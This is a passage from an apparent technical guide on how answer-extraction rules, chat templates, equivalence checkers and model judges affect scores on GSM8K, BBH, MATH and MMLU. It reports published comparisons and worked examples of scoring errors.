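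The third rule searches for "answer is" or "final answer", or for a closing equals sign with a number, and falls back on the last number if it finds none of these. Verma reports that these patterns also matched intermediate arithmetic, even though the rule looks like the most careful of the three. In Janet's problem, for example, it could extract the 9 from a line reading "16 − 3 − 4 = 9".

This rule uses the same last-number search as the first rule, but only when no earlier pattern matches. Any output on which the first rule succeeded and this one failed must therefore have matched an earlier pattern. There were at least 472 such outputs (1,192 − 720). Adding patterns to an extractor can thus lower its accuracy if they run before a pattern that works.

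The marker rule scores 87.87% here, but in the same book's experiment on generation caps, Verma reports a "strict" accuracy of 92.04% for the same model, test set and 512-token cap. That is about 55 more correct answers, and it is higher than the last-number score here. Chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain the gap, since two of Verma's cap experiments differed by only one problem at this setting. The prompts or the two strict rules probably differ, but Verma doesn't explain the discrepancy. The three scores in the table can be compared with one another because they come from identical text, but the two "strict" figures are not interchangeable.

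### How large the gap can be

Verma found a fairly small gap of 2.5 points between the marker rule and the last-number rule, but the choice of rule can also decide whether a change to a model looks harmful. Da and colleagues compared Llama-3-8B with FlexiDepth, a modified version that skips some of the model's layers for each token to save computation. Both models received five solved examples through a chat template. FlexiDepth scored 5.53 points lower than the original under flexible extraction and 5.31 points higher under strict extraction.

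Each rule failed more often on a different model. The original Llama often left out the marker or put something other than a number after it, so strict extraction found no usable answer in 271 of its 1,319 outputs, compared with 121 of FlexiDepth's. Flexible extraction misread none of the original's outputs, but in 38 of FlexiDepth's, the model added a line such as "Confidence: 95%" after its answer, and flexible extraction took the number from that line instead.

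Da and colleagues therefore scored both models with a composite rule that uses the strict result if there is one and the flexible result otherwise. FlexiDepth scored 3.26 points below the original. This is the most believable of the three figures, because the composite rule takes the marked answer before the confidence line and still finds answers that have no marker. The 38 misread outputs account for most of what flexible extraction got wrong, since the difference between 5.53 and 3.26 points is about 30 answers.

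The composite still returns the wrong number when the strict rule does, as with a numbered heading. Da and colleagues found that strict extraction returned a wrong answer and flexible extraction the right one on at most 0.61% of the outputs in any of their runs, so this weakness had little effect there. The share could be higher for a model that often uses numbered headings.

Base models and chat models probably tend to fail in different ways. A base model has little guidance except the solved examples, so it should usually copy their "####" line. Its typical fault is continuing into another problem, which mostly hurts flexible extraction. A chat model usually stops after answering, but it may format the answer as it learned to in training, with a box or a dollar sign, which hurts strict extraction. The original Llama's 271 unusable outputs are consistent with this pattern. It remains a rule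 of thumb, since Verma's experiment covers only one model and the book notes that comparing base and chat models would need a separate study.

Lyu's results show that a strict rule can also work well for base models when it matches where they put their answers. Lyu tested several base models, and versions of them trained further with reinforcement learning, on GSM8K and MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. The strict rule read only the last `\boxed{}`. In both groups of models, 96% to 97% of the outputs in which a more lenient extractor found an answer contained a box, so the two rules gave nearly the same improvement from training. The harness's "####" rule would have found almost nothing in those boxed answers, but that would reflect the mismatch between prompt and extractor more than anything about the models.

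Published scores often come from setups that differ in more than the extractor. zhuqiangLu got 64% for DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct from the harness's `gsm8k_cot` task, against about 82% from DeepSeek's own evaluation code. A revised configuration reproduced the higher figure on 50 problems, but it changed the prompt, the extraction code and the handling of a special token at the start of the text, so the 18-point gap can't be attributed to extraction alone. Re-scoring the original outputs with DeepSeek's extractor would have isolated the extractor's effect.

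### Which score to report

Under strict extraction, a model gets credit only if it solves the problem and writes the answer in the prescribed place. A comment on the strict rule in Oumi's code reads, "this also tests the formatting of the model". To get credit under flexible extraction, the model must solve the problem and write no other number after the answer. Neither score measures arithmetic alone, and the difference between them is not the number of formatting errors.

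To see why, let b be the number of items that only strict extraction marks correct, c the number that only flexible extraction marks correct, and n the number of items. Then:

flexible score − strict score = (c − b) / n

The gap is zero whenever b equals c, even if both are large. In the table of eight endings, for example, both are 2. In Verma's data, c − b is 33, but b could be 0 or 100. To find out whether the rules agree, an evaluator has to compare them item by item, which takes a few lines of code on stored outputs.

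Some studies, such as *A Systematic Evaluation of On-Device LLMs* (2025), report only the higher of the two GSM8K scores. This is a reasonable guard against a complete mismatch between rule and model, but it can result in comparing one model's strict score with another's flexible score. It also keeps all the errors of whichever rule it picks. For FlexiDepth, the higher score would still be lowered by either the 121 outputs without a usable marker or the 38 misread ones, while the composite avoids most of both problems. Counting an item as correct when either rule gives the right answer would be too lenient, because it uses the reference answer to choose between two candidates.

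The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) also gives two GSM8K scores, "strict" and "loose", but both use the same extractor. It tries a list of patterns, including "####" and "answer is", and falls back on a number near the end of the text. The strict score requires an exact match, while the loose score requires only a substring match. The report uses the loose score because Gemma 3 models did badly under the strict one. A loose score of this kind is not equivalent to flexible extraction, because a substring match may accept "180" for "18", depending on how the code applies it.

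Picking the rule after seeing the scores is a risk in all of these cases. *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* handles it well. The strict rule had failed on 227 to 266 test outputs in each of three runs, while flexible extraction failed on at most one. The study still kept strict extraction as its primary measure, wrote down the plan for the flexible analysis before computing it, and labelled those results as post hoc. It also ran the harness's filter code over the saved text, and all 13,428 extractions matched its own. This is a sensible check for anyone who re-implements these rules.

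It makes sense to report both scores for most evaluations, since the harness computes both from one run. The exception is when the prompt never shows or requests "####", because the strict score is then close to meaningless and would be misleading as a measure of the model's accuracy. If another program will read the model's answers at the marker, the strict score is the relevant one, because that program can't use an unmarked answer. For comparing how well two models solve the problems, the composite is usually the better headline figure, with the two separate scores beside it.

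The report should give the pattern, say which match it takes, and describe the normalisation, because the labels alone are ambiguous. Verma also advises checking the extractor against a hand-labelled sample of outputs, including some with intermediate numbers, units, several boxes or broken formatting. The outputs on which strict and flexible extraction disagree are a good place to start, since at least one rule must be wrong on each.

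## Few-shot prompts and answer patterns in BBH

To score BBH, evaluators get the model to finish with a fixed sentence, "So the answer is X.", and extract X. They usually teach this sentence with a few-shot chain-of-thought prompt, which puts several solved questions before the real one and shows the reasoning for each before its answer. They rely on a fixed sentence because BBH has no marker like GSM8K's "####", and most of its answers aren't numbers, so taking the last number wouldn't work.

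### Reasoning and format in the solved examples

The solved examples lead the model to write out its reasoning and show it the closing sentence that the extractor depends on. Adding examples can raise a score through either effect.

Suzgun and colleagues compared chain-of-thought prompts with answer-only prompts, whose examples give each question and its answer with no reasoning in between. Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) with Codex, an OpenAI model trained heavily on code, and closely matched the original accuracies on every task except word sorting. The chain-of-thought prompts did better on average. For Codex, this was mainly because of large gains on algorithmic tasks, such as evaluating Boolean expressions. On natural-language tasks, its accuracy improved little or fell.

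Schaeffer and colleagues also rewrote the reasoning in the examples as nonsense, but kept the correct final answers and the closing sentence. In one example, they changed "not not True" to "not True" on the grounds that English does not permit multiple negatives. Codex scored almost as well with these examples as with the sound ones, and better than with answer-only examples.

The examples probably did more than teach Codex the format. Codex almost always produced an answer under all three prompts, so missing answers can't explain much of the difference. A more likely explanation is that writing out steps helps a model even when the steps in the examples make no sense. Codex is an old model and the only one in the experiment, so this is weak evidence about how current models use examples.

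For newer models, format seems to matter more. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested instruction-tuned models on GSM8K and MATH. Solved examples appeared to help at first, but the scoring code took the last number in each output, and models without examples often put their answers in a box. Once the code read the box, recent strong models such as the larger Qwen2.5 versions did as well or better without examples in most settings.

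Cheng and colleagues also removed the content of the GSM8K examples bit by bit, keeping the original scoring code. Replacing each question and its reasoning with "xxx" but leaving "So the answer is ..." still gave better scores than using no examples. Replacing that phrase too brought the scores back to the level without examples. But weaker or older models, such as LLaMA2-7B, gained from examples even with the corrected scoring code, so the examples probably did help them reason.

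These experiments cover only mathematics, and BBH examples contain information that mathematics examples don't need. In the task on closing brackets, the solved answers have a space between brackets, as in "] } ]". A model given no examples might write "]}]", which exact match rejects.

### The harness's template and its pattern

Version 3.0 of the LM Evaluation Harness's few-shot template puts three solved examples before each question. Every question starts with "Q:" and every solution with "A: Let's think step by step." A blank line separates one example from the next. The settings that matter most for scoring are these, plus an end-of-text marker among the stop strings:

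```
max_gen_toks: 1024
until: ["Q", "\n\n"]
regex_pattern: "(?<=the answer is )(.*)(?=.)"
```

The pattern has three parts. `(?<=the answer is )` requires the match to start right after "the answer is" and a space. `(.*)` matches as many characters as possible up to the end of the line. `(?=.)` requires at least one more character after the match.

The final full stop in the pattern was presumably meant to match a literal full stop, but because it is unescaped, it matches any character. `(.*)` first matches the whole rest of the line, so the search has to shorten that match by one character to leave something for the final full stop to match. The extracted answer is therefore the rest of the line without its last character, whatever that character is.

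The table applies the pattern to a Boolean expression whose correct answer is False.

| End of the output | Extracted text | Score |
|---|---|---|
| `So the answer is False.` | `False` | 1 |
| `So the answer is False` | `Fals` | 0 |
| `The answer is False.` | `[invalid]` | 0 |
| `So the answer is: False.` | `[invalid]` | 0 |
| `So the answer is **False**.` | `**False**` | 0 |
| `**So the answer is False.**` | `False.*` | 0 |
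| `So the answer is False. This follows from step 2.` | `False. This follows from step 2` | 0 |
| A blank line, then `So the answer is False.` | `[invalid]` | 0 |

All eight solutions are correct, but seven score 0. "The answer is" fails because the pattern is case-sensitive and has a lowercase "t". The colon fails because the pattern requires a space directly after "is". In the last row, the pattern would have worked, but generation stopped at the blank line, so the output file doesn't include the conclusion.

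Four of the seven failures return some text, so they count as successful extractions and the extraction rate stays high. A list of the distinct strings that the extractor returned on each task is more informative. On Boolean expressions, the list should contain only "True" and "False", so a few hundred cases of "Fals" and "Tru" would be easy to notice. Lettered options fail in the same way, with "(B)" becoming "(B" when there is no full stop. A model that repeats the option's text after its letter also gets no credit.

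The template file also contains two settings for exact match, one to ignore capitalization and one to ignore punctuation, but leaves both off. Turning on the punctuation setting would fix some formatting mismatches, since it would delete the asterisks around a bold answer and make "(B" equal to "(B)". But it would also make scoring unreliable on the bracket task, where every correct answer consists of brackets and spaces. After the deletion, any answer with the right number of spaced brackets would match.

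A safer repair is to re-score the stored outputs with a pattern that ignores capitalization, allows a colon and captures the whole line, and then to delete any asterisks and one final full stop from the captured text. This would fix five of the seven failures in the table. The answer followed by another sentence would still fail, and recovering the answer after the blank line would require a new run.

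Akter, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities*, found that some models reached the right option on BBH but did not write the closing sentence word for word, ending instead with something like "answer: (B)". For multiple-choice tasks, they changed the rule to take the last word of the output, which fails if the model adds the option's text after the letter. They kept the old rule for free-form tasks, where a model that phrased its conclusion differently could still be marked wrong despite a correct answer.

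### Stops, cap and the repeated sentence

The example solutions use single line breaks, so a model that copies their layout closely won't trigger the blank-line stop before its conclusion. If a chat model puts blank lines between steps, its output ends after the first paragraph, and the truncation rate stays low, as it did with the colon in GSM8K.

The other stop string, "Q", matches any capital Q in the reasoning, so it can cut a solution short. For example, one BBH task asks for film recommendations, and a solution that mentioned *Quiz Show* would end at that title. The stop string "Q:" would avoid this and still catch the start of an invented question.

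A cap of 1,024 tokens was enough for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K in Verma's experiment, but BBH solutions vary more in length. In the examples for the bracket task, the solution has a new line for every symbol, and the longest example covers 29 symbols. *Ambient LLMs* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, ran BBH with a cap of only 512 tokens. It makes sense to check the truncation rate for each task separately, because one task with long solutions can lose many answers while barely changing the overall rate.

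Version 3.0 also mistakenly included "Let's think step by step." twice in a row in the examples for many tasks. The template added the sentence before each solution, but the stored solutions for those tasks already began with it. The real question had the sentence only once, so a model that imitated the examples would start by repeating it.

Release 0.4.9.1 of the harness removed the repetition, according to Ecosyste.ms. The task's README, *BigBenchHard*, lists the change under version 4.0, dated July 2025. It also lists a change to the separator between prompt and solution, which is now empty because the prompt already ends in a line break. The version 4.0 entry lists no change to the pattern or the stop strings.

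Neither page gives scores from before and after the change. A redundant sentence probably has little effect on a strong model, but the two versions send different prompts, so small differences between their scores mean very little. The harness prints each task's version number next to its score. For a more recent installation, such as EleutherAI's *lm-eval 0.4.12* (2026), the template file in the package shows the answer pattern and stop sequences in use.

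### Prompts without examples

A zero-shot prompt contains no solved examples. In 2022, Kojima, Gu and colleagues showed that models could reason without them if the prompt added "Let's think step by step" before the answer. Like a BBH example, that sentence prompts the model to reason, but it doesn't tell the model how to end its response.

EleutherAI's *lm-eval v0.4.2 Release Notes* record a change to the prompts and answer patterns that raised the score of the model Orca 2 from 0% to 42% on the zero-shot chain-of-thought version of BBH. Because the prompts and patterns changed together, the 42 points can't be divided between them. Several BBH tasks have only two possible answers, so a model that guessed at random would get about half of those questions right. A score as far below chance as 0% nearly always points to a fault in the scoring.

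An explicit instruction can specify the answer format when a prompt has no examples. EvalScope's BBH prompt includes an instruction to give the final answer as "So the answer is [ANSWER]", without quotation marks or Markdown such as bold type. The prompt has three solved examples by default, and the instruction remains if the user sets that number to zero. EvalScope also reduces multiple-choice answers to a single letter before comparing them, so brackets around the letter don't affect the comparison.

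Instructions work better on some models than others. When Lyu asked base models to box their answers, they did so more often than without the request, but less often than the versions trained further with reinforcement learning. Examples are the safer choice for base models, which may follow three examples of a closing sentence more reliably than one request for it.

The harness offers four versions of BBH, with or without examples and with or without written reasoning. The task name `bbh` selects the version with both, but papers don't always use it. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) ran BBH without examples or chain-of-thought prompting and scored it by a flexible exact match, whereas *Ambient LLMs* used three examples with reasoning. Both call the result BBH, but their scores shouldn't go in the same column of a table, given how much written reasoning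 helped Codex on the algorithmic tasks.

### What a chat template changes

A plain BBH prompt ends partway through an answer, with the line "A: Let's think step by step.", and the model continues from there. If the harness wraps the whole prompt in a chat template, the examples, the question and the start of the answer all become part of one user message, and the model starts a new reply. It is then more likely to write as it would for a user, with blank lines between paragraphs, bold type and a conclusion in its own words, all of which the few-shot template handles badly.

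The harness can also send the examples as separate turns, with each question as a user message and each solution as an assistant message. The solutions then appear as the model's own earlier replies, all ending in the required sentence. This should preserve the format better than one long message, but evaluators need to check each model's extraction rate to confirm it. In the LM Evaluation Harness, `--apply_chat_template` turns on the chat template and `--fewshot_as_multiturn` splits the examples into turns.

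*Ambient LLMs* sends the MATH examples as earlier turns of a chat but sends GSM8K and BBH as plain text, even though the models it tests are instruction-tuned. Plain text is a defensible choice for BBH because the prompt includes a partly written answer in the layout that the extractor expects, but the resulting score may not reflect how the model behaves in a chat product.

*Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) measured the template's effect while keeping the prompt's content fixed. On 200 math problems from DART-Math, applying the template lowered the accuracy of all six models, most of them substantially. Lower accuracy alone doesn't show whether the models solved fewer problems or wrote their answers where the extractor missed them.

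The same study found that the earlier code it was trying to reproduce applied a chat template to three Qwen models but not to LLaMA-3.2-3B. Such a choice can be reasonable for each model separately, but a comparison between the models then includes the effect of the template.

The prompt's opening sentence poses a further problem for reasoning models. *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (2025), a report on language models for finance, criticises the LM Evaluation Harness for putting "Let's think step by step" into chat-formatted prompts. Its example is MMLU-Pro, but BBH's prompt contains the same sentence. The prompt's layout makes a Qwen model in thinking mode more likely to reason in its reply instead of before it. For such a model, the sentence is redundant at best. Measuring any loss in score would require runs with and without it.

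None of these studies reports how much the template changes BBH scores. An evaluator can measure this by running a few dozen questions from each task as plain text, as one user message and as separate turns, then comparing the extraction rates and extracted strings before looking at accuracy. If one layout has lower accuracy but the same rate of usable answers, the model is probably answering less well with that layout.

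### BBH scored by likelihood

The second Open LLM Leaderboard scored BBH tasks by likelihood instead of extracting answers, so a missing full stop or a blank line couldn't affect the scores.

The likelihood version doesn't let the model write out its reasoning first, because the harness scores the options immediately after the question. It is therefore closer to Suzgun and colleagues' answer-only prompts than to their chain-of-thought prompts. It also needs a list of options. Lettered and True or False questions already have one, but a task such as sorting words has no short natural list, so an evaluator has to leave the task out or invent wrong answers for it.

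Hugging Face also rescaled the leaderboard's scores so that random guessing gives 0 and a perfect result gives 100:

rescaled score = 100 × (raw score − chance) / (100 − chance)

The effect of rescaling depends on the number of options. With two options, chance is 50%, so a raw score of 60% becomes 20. With five options, chance is 20%, so the same raw score becomes 50. A rescaled score is therefore not the percentage of questions answered correctly, and it is usually much lower than the raw score.

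Likelihood scoring suits base models, but the generated version is more relevant for a chat model that people will use with reasoning on. The difference also affects research that reuses published scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* used BBH results from the leaderboard to estimate models' underlying capabilities, so its estimates describe what models could do without writing anything before answering.

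### Averaging the tasks

Finally, a harness has to combine the 27 task scores into one. Version 3.0 of the few-shot template weights each task by its number of questions, so every question counts equally. *Ambient LLMs* takes the plain mean of the 27 tasks. Some evaluators may instead follow the original count of 23 tasks, merging the three sizes of logical deduction into one score and the three sizes of tracking shuffled objects into another.

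Suppose a model gets 60% on those six sub-tasks, 40% on the three smallest (511 questions in total) and 80% on the other 18. All sub-tasks except the three smallest have 250 questions each.

| What counts equally | Calculation | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 6,511 questions | (4,500 × 80 + 1,500 × 60 + 511 × 40) / 6,511 | 72.3% |
| Each of the 27 tasks | (18 × 80 + 6 × 60 + 3 × 40) / 27 | 71.1% |
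| Each of the 23 original tasks | (18 × 80 + 2 × 60 + 3 × 40) / 23 | 73.0% |

The averages differ by up to 1.9 points for identical answers. Averaging over questions instead of over the 27 tasks usually changes the score by less than that, because 24 of the tasks are the same size. In the example it changes the score by 1.1 points, but only because the model does much worse on the small tasks. Merging the sub-tasks can change the score more, since it cuts the combined weight of logical deduction and object tracking from 22% to 9%.

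EleutherAI's notes for version 0.4.2 list a fix to how tasks are weighted by size. Even when the method is known, a group average from an earlier version may therefore not match one computed now from the same task scores.

An extraction fault on a single task can have a larger effect than all of this. If a model omits the full stop after its brackets and scores 0 on that task instead of 80%, its size-weighted average falls by 3.1 points, and the average alone doesn't show why. Publishing all 27 task scores makes such a fault visible and lets readers compute whichever average they need.

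## Replacing patterns with equivalence checkers and model readers

Each fix to a pattern handles one more answer format, but the next model may use a different one. Evaluators have four main alternatives. An equivalence checker converts the model's answer and the reference answer into mathematical expressions and tests whether they are equal. A small reader model is fine-tuned only to find or check answers. A general-purpose large model can be prompted to do the same job. The harness can also prompt the tested model to restate its answer in a form that is easy to extract.

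### Checking whether two expressions are equal

According to Ecosyste.ms, Math-Verify, an open-source equivalence checker from Hugging Face, works in three steps. It searches the model's output with a ranked list of patterns, from the most specific answer format to the loosest, starting with the last match of each pattern. It then tries to convert the matches to SymPy, a Python library for algebra, and keeps the first one that converts. Finally, it compares the result with the reference answer.

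The conversion should fix several of the GSM8K failures. A stray "$." is not an expression, so the search moves on to another match, and 18.00 equals 18 as a number. In the example on the project page for Hugging Face's *Math-Verify*, the reference is the union of {1,3} and {2,4} and the answer is {1,2,3,4}. A string comparison would reject that answer, although the two are equal. A comment there warns that the order of the arguments matters, with the reference first.

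The second Open LLM Leaderboard shows how much an equivalence checker can change. Its MATH-Hard test contained 1,324 problems from the hardest level of MATH. Models had to end with "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct.", and the scorer converted the bracketed part with SymPy. In February 2025 Hugging Face replaced this scorer with Math-Verify and re-scored all 3,751 models. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) gives examples of failures at each stage, including these:

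| Stage | Model's answer | Old scorer | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | `So it's \frac{1}{9}` | Found nothing | 1/9 |
| Parsing | `The final answer is $2x + 4y + z - 19 = 0$. I hope it is correct.` | 0 | The whole equation |
| Comparison | `0.333333`, compared with `1/3` | Not equal | Equal |

In the second row, the model used the required sentence and still lost credit. The third row is a judgement call, because a teacher who asked for an exact value might reject 0.333333.

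On average, models had 61 more answers marked correct, a gain of 4.66 points. The largest gains were 8.27 points in algebra and 6.93 in prealgebra, where answers are often sets or matrices. A run log in the forum post *Cannot replicate leaderboard MATH scores* lists 307 and 193 problems for these subjects, so they account for about 39 of the 61. Gains varied widely between model families. Scores more than doubled for Qwen models. They nearly tripled for DeepSeek models, because these models usually put their answers in a box that the old scorer couldn't read. Some models rose 200 places or more on the overall leaderboard, though the top four stayed the same.

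A higher score doesn't prove that a checker is better, because one that accepted every answer would give the highest scores. The project page ranks Math-Verify above two other evaluators because it gave a higher score, 0.1328 against 0.1288 and 0.0802. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) provide a better test in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They used GPT-4o to label 8,000 responses to mathematics problems, checked 1,000 of the labels against human judgements, and ran three rule-based checkers, including Math-Verify, on the responses of one strong model. Precision, the share of accepted answers that were correct, was above 99%. Recall, the share of correct answers that the checkers accepted, averaged 86% and fell to 78% on the hardest dataset. Most of the answers newly marked correct on the leaderboard were therefore probably correct, and some correct answers probably still scored 0.

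Recall was also lower for stronger models, which solve more of the problems with complicated answers, so a rule-based checker can understate a strong model's lead over a weak one.

How a checker is configured matters as much as which library it uses. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an audit in which four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct rewrites of reference answers. In one configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused most of the failures. *TinyV* (2025) describes another rule-based checker that could reject "f(x)=2x" because the reference had a space before the x. The audit also found that one configuration accepted incorrect answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more. A MATH scorer from PyTorch compares expressions symbolically if Math-Verify is installed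 and compares strings if it isn't, so the same code can give different scores on two machines.

Rule-based checkers do much worse outside mathematics. *General-Reasoner* (2025) compared checkers on 50,000 answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct, drawn from many subjects. A checker based on Math-Verify agreed on 22.2% of them and a trained model reader on 78.7%. The gap was widest for answers that were lists or text. Since the sample contained only answers that Gemini had accepted, the comparison doesn't show how often the trained reader accepts wrong ones.

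### Small trained readers

xFinder is a family of models fine-tuned to read a question, its options and a model's output, and to return the option that the output chose or "[No valid answer]". Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, compared it with a list of 18 patterns. Eight small models answered the 5,700 questions of MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset of MMLU, under four prompts, and four annotators recorded the choice made in 1,000 of the outputs. The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

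κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

When the prompt required a fixed answer format with no reasoning, kappa was 0.979 for the patterns and 0.984 for the 8-billion-parameter xFinder. When the prompt asked for reasoning first, which made the outputs longer, kappa fell more for the patterns (to 0.843) than for xFinder (to 0.897). Agreement among the annotators was still 0.970.

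This difference changed whether reasoning appeared to help. Scored by patterns, the eight models averaged 57.6% on MMLU-Redux with reasoning and 57.7% with a fixed format alone. Scored by xFinder, they averaged 60.3% and 58.0%. The patterns had found no answer in 8.2% of the outputs with reasoning. They can also return the wrong letter. One of the 18 matches "is" followed by a capital letter and a full stop, so it would extract A from "The first option to rule out is A." if no earlier pattern matched.

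xFinder makes other errors. In one output, the model reasoned that most Venus figurines come from Europe and then wrote "Answer: B. Africa". The annotators labelled such outputs invalid, but xFinder usually returns an option. On 1,000 outputs that Molfese and colleagues altered to contradict their own reasoning, the larger xFinder flagged only 1.9%. It is debatable whether this is an error, since a pattern would also return B and so would a user who read only the last line. Only 23 of the 1,000 hand-labelled outputs contained conflicting answers, so the choice has little effect on most scores.

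A more serious fault is that a model reader may answer the question itself instead of extracting an answer. Molfese and colleagues gave xFinder texts that listed all the options and said one was correct, without saying which. On MMLU-Redux, the larger xFinder picked an option in 58.9% of cases, and 68.2% of those picks were correct, far more than guessing would give. The 500-million-parameter version picked one in 45.7% of cases, and 29.3% of those picks were correct, which is closer to guessing. The tested model can therefore get credit for an answer it never gave. Real outputs rarely look like these texts, though reasoning cut off by the generation cap may resemble them.

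### Parsing failures across 36 models

A trained model reader can also check directly whether a response agrees with the reference, without extracting an answer. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) built such a reader and compared it with patterns on outputs from 36 open models on 15 tasks. The prompts allowed each model to reason first and asked it to finish with "Final answer: X". The table gives the percentage of outputs in which the pattern found no such answer. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

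| Model | MMLU | GPQA | DROP | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 94.1 | 83.0 | 39.7 | 6.3 | 54.1 |
| Llama-3 1B | 9.0 | 36.4 | 53.0 | 28.1 | 84.9 |
| Llama-3 8B | 2.6 | 25.2 | 7.7 | 1.2 | 18.5 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.9 | 7.4 | 0.0 | 25.4 | 92.1 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 1.6 | 51.1 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 15.8 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 0.1 | 7.8 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 6.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.1 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.2 |

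Larger models usually follow the format better, but Llama-3 70B fails to follow it in 92.1% of its MATH outputs, more often than the 1B model in the same family. A test on MMLU would not have predicted this. Some failures on GPQA and MATH may be truncated outputs, since the generation cap was 2,048 tokens.

A score can be wrong even when answer extraction rarely fails. Qwen-3 32B almost always wrote "Final answer:" on MMLU, yet its score was 27.9 points too low and its rank among the 36 models fell by 19 places. Nearly all of the loss came when the extracted text was compared with the reference. The study attributes many such mismatches to wordy answers, so the model may have repeated the option's text after its letter.

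The same happened on MATH, even though the study compared answers with Math-Verify. In one example, the model wrote `Final answer: \( \boxed{45} \)` and the reference was 45, but the item scored 0. Math-Verify can read boxed answers on its own, so the fault probably lies in how the pattern and the checker were combined.

BERT-as-a-Judge is a 210-million-parameter encoder, a model that reads a whole text at once and classifies it instead of writing a reply. It takes the question, the response and the reference answer, and outputs a probability that the response is correct. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained it on about a million examples labelled by a much larger model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5. Measured against Nemotron's labels on test outputs, its accuracy was 98.8% on GSM8K, 98.5% on MMLU and 93.7% on MATH, compared with 94.4%, 88.1% and 73.3% for the patterns. Its accuracy usually fell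 by less than a point on outputs from models excluded from the training data.

### Large models as judges

A large model can act as a judge without extra training. BERT-as-a-Judge gives the model the question, the reference and the response, with instructions to compare only the final answer with the reference and reply "Final answer: True" or "Final answer: False". With this prompt, Qwen-3 14B judged 99.0% of GSM8K responses and 93.6% of MATH responses correctly, about the same as the small encoder. Letting the judges reason first didn't help, and increasing model size beyond roughly 10 billion parameters helped little.

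A model's size and name are poor guides to how accurately it judges answers. Qwen-3 0.6B was right on 71.2% of GSM8K responses before fine-tuning and 97.2% after. JudgeLM, a family of models made for judging, was right on 26.7% to 44.3%. JudgeLM normally scores answers from 1 to 10, and the study treated a score above 5 as a verdict of correct, a cutoff that may not suit these models.

Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, found even larger differences on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with free-text answers. They had several judge models grade the same answers from Qwen3-32B. The measured accuracy was 3.1% with Qwen3-32B as judge, 49.5% with Qwen3-14B and 93.9% with R1-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. In a sample of 100 answers, Qwen3-32B rejected 43 of the 51 that people accepted. Jo and colleagues call this model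 bias. But the 46-point gap between the two Qwen3 judges could also come from how the code read their verdicts, which are generated text and also need an extractor.

A model can instead extract the answer, and a program can then compare it with the reference. The reference then can't influence what the model extracts, and anyone can inspect the extracted string. A MATH-500 scorer from Hazy Research first has a model judge the answer, and uses extraction and normalisation only if that step fails.

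Huang and colleagues use the opposite order, running a rule-based checker first and then a model only on the answers the checker rejects. This takes less compute and is probably safer. It raised recall by about three points while precision stayed above 98%. A trained 1.5-billion-parameter reader recovered 86% of the correct answers that Math-Verify had rejected, with 90% precision. The larger Qwen2.5-7B, without that training, recovered 51%, with 84% precision.

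Accuracy depends on when the code calls the model. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues called their encoder only if the pattern found nothing, accuracy on multiple choice rose from 88.8% to 90.5%, compared with 97.7% for the encoder alone. This approach cannot correct cases where the pattern found an answer but the comparison wrongly rejected it, as happened with Qwen-3 32B on MMLU.

### Asking the model to restate its answer

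Jo and colleagues' method, Answer Regeneration, uses the tested model as the reader. After the model finishes, the harness sends it the original prompt and its whole output, followed by "Answer:", with thinking switched off. On multiple-choice questions, the harness compares the probabilities of the option letters. On other tasks, the model writes a short answer that a simple rule can extract.

They tested five open reasoning models with a generation cap of 4,096 tokens. On MMLU, restating scored between 1.2 and 5.0 points higher than the best of five extraction rules for each model. The rules had put Qwen3-14B ahead of Qwen3-32B, and restating put the larger model first. These are GSM8K results for three of the models, in per cent:

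| Method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B | R1-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness's strict rule | 3.3 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Harness's flexible rule | 33.3 | 19.3 | 69.2 |
| Prompt requests a set format | 93.5 | 88.6 | 54.8 |
| Wider list of answer phrases | 89.6 | 91.9 | 63.1 |
| Restated answer | 95.0 | 91.1 | 76.0 |

Restating is the only method in the table that works reasonably well for all three models without a rule tuned to each, although the list of phrases scores slightly higher for Qwen3-8B.

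The second call may give the model another chance to solve the problem. Jo and colleagues also tried other models for the restating step, and the results on this point were mixed. Qwen3-32B's MMLU outputs scored 86.9% when Gemma-3 1B restated the answers and 87.1% when Qwen3-32B restated its own. A 1-billion-parameter model could hardly reach that score by itself, so it must mostly have taken its answers from Qwen3-32B's outputs. But R1-Llama-8B's outputs scored 68.8% when it restated its own answers and 72.5% when Qwen3-8B restated them, which suggests that the stronger model sometimes supplied the answer itself. Jo and colleagues sensibly recommend using the tested model for both steps.

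Outputs that stop before the model has finished reasoning are harder to score, and they made up between 2.8% and 6.8% of the MMLU outputs. Comparing letter probabilities always yields a letter, so some of these outputs are marked correct by chance. This may be acceptable when comparing what models know, but the score no longer reflects what a user would have received. Reporting the unfinished outputs separately avoids the problem.

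### Cost, drift and systematic errors

Compute is the weakest objection to model readers. BERT-as-a-Judge takes about 200 milliseconds per response on a laptop processor, so the 1,319 answers of GSM8K would take under five minutes. A large judge needs much more compute, and having the model restate its answer requires it to process its whole output again. However, a rule-based first pass greatly reduces the number of calls to a judge.

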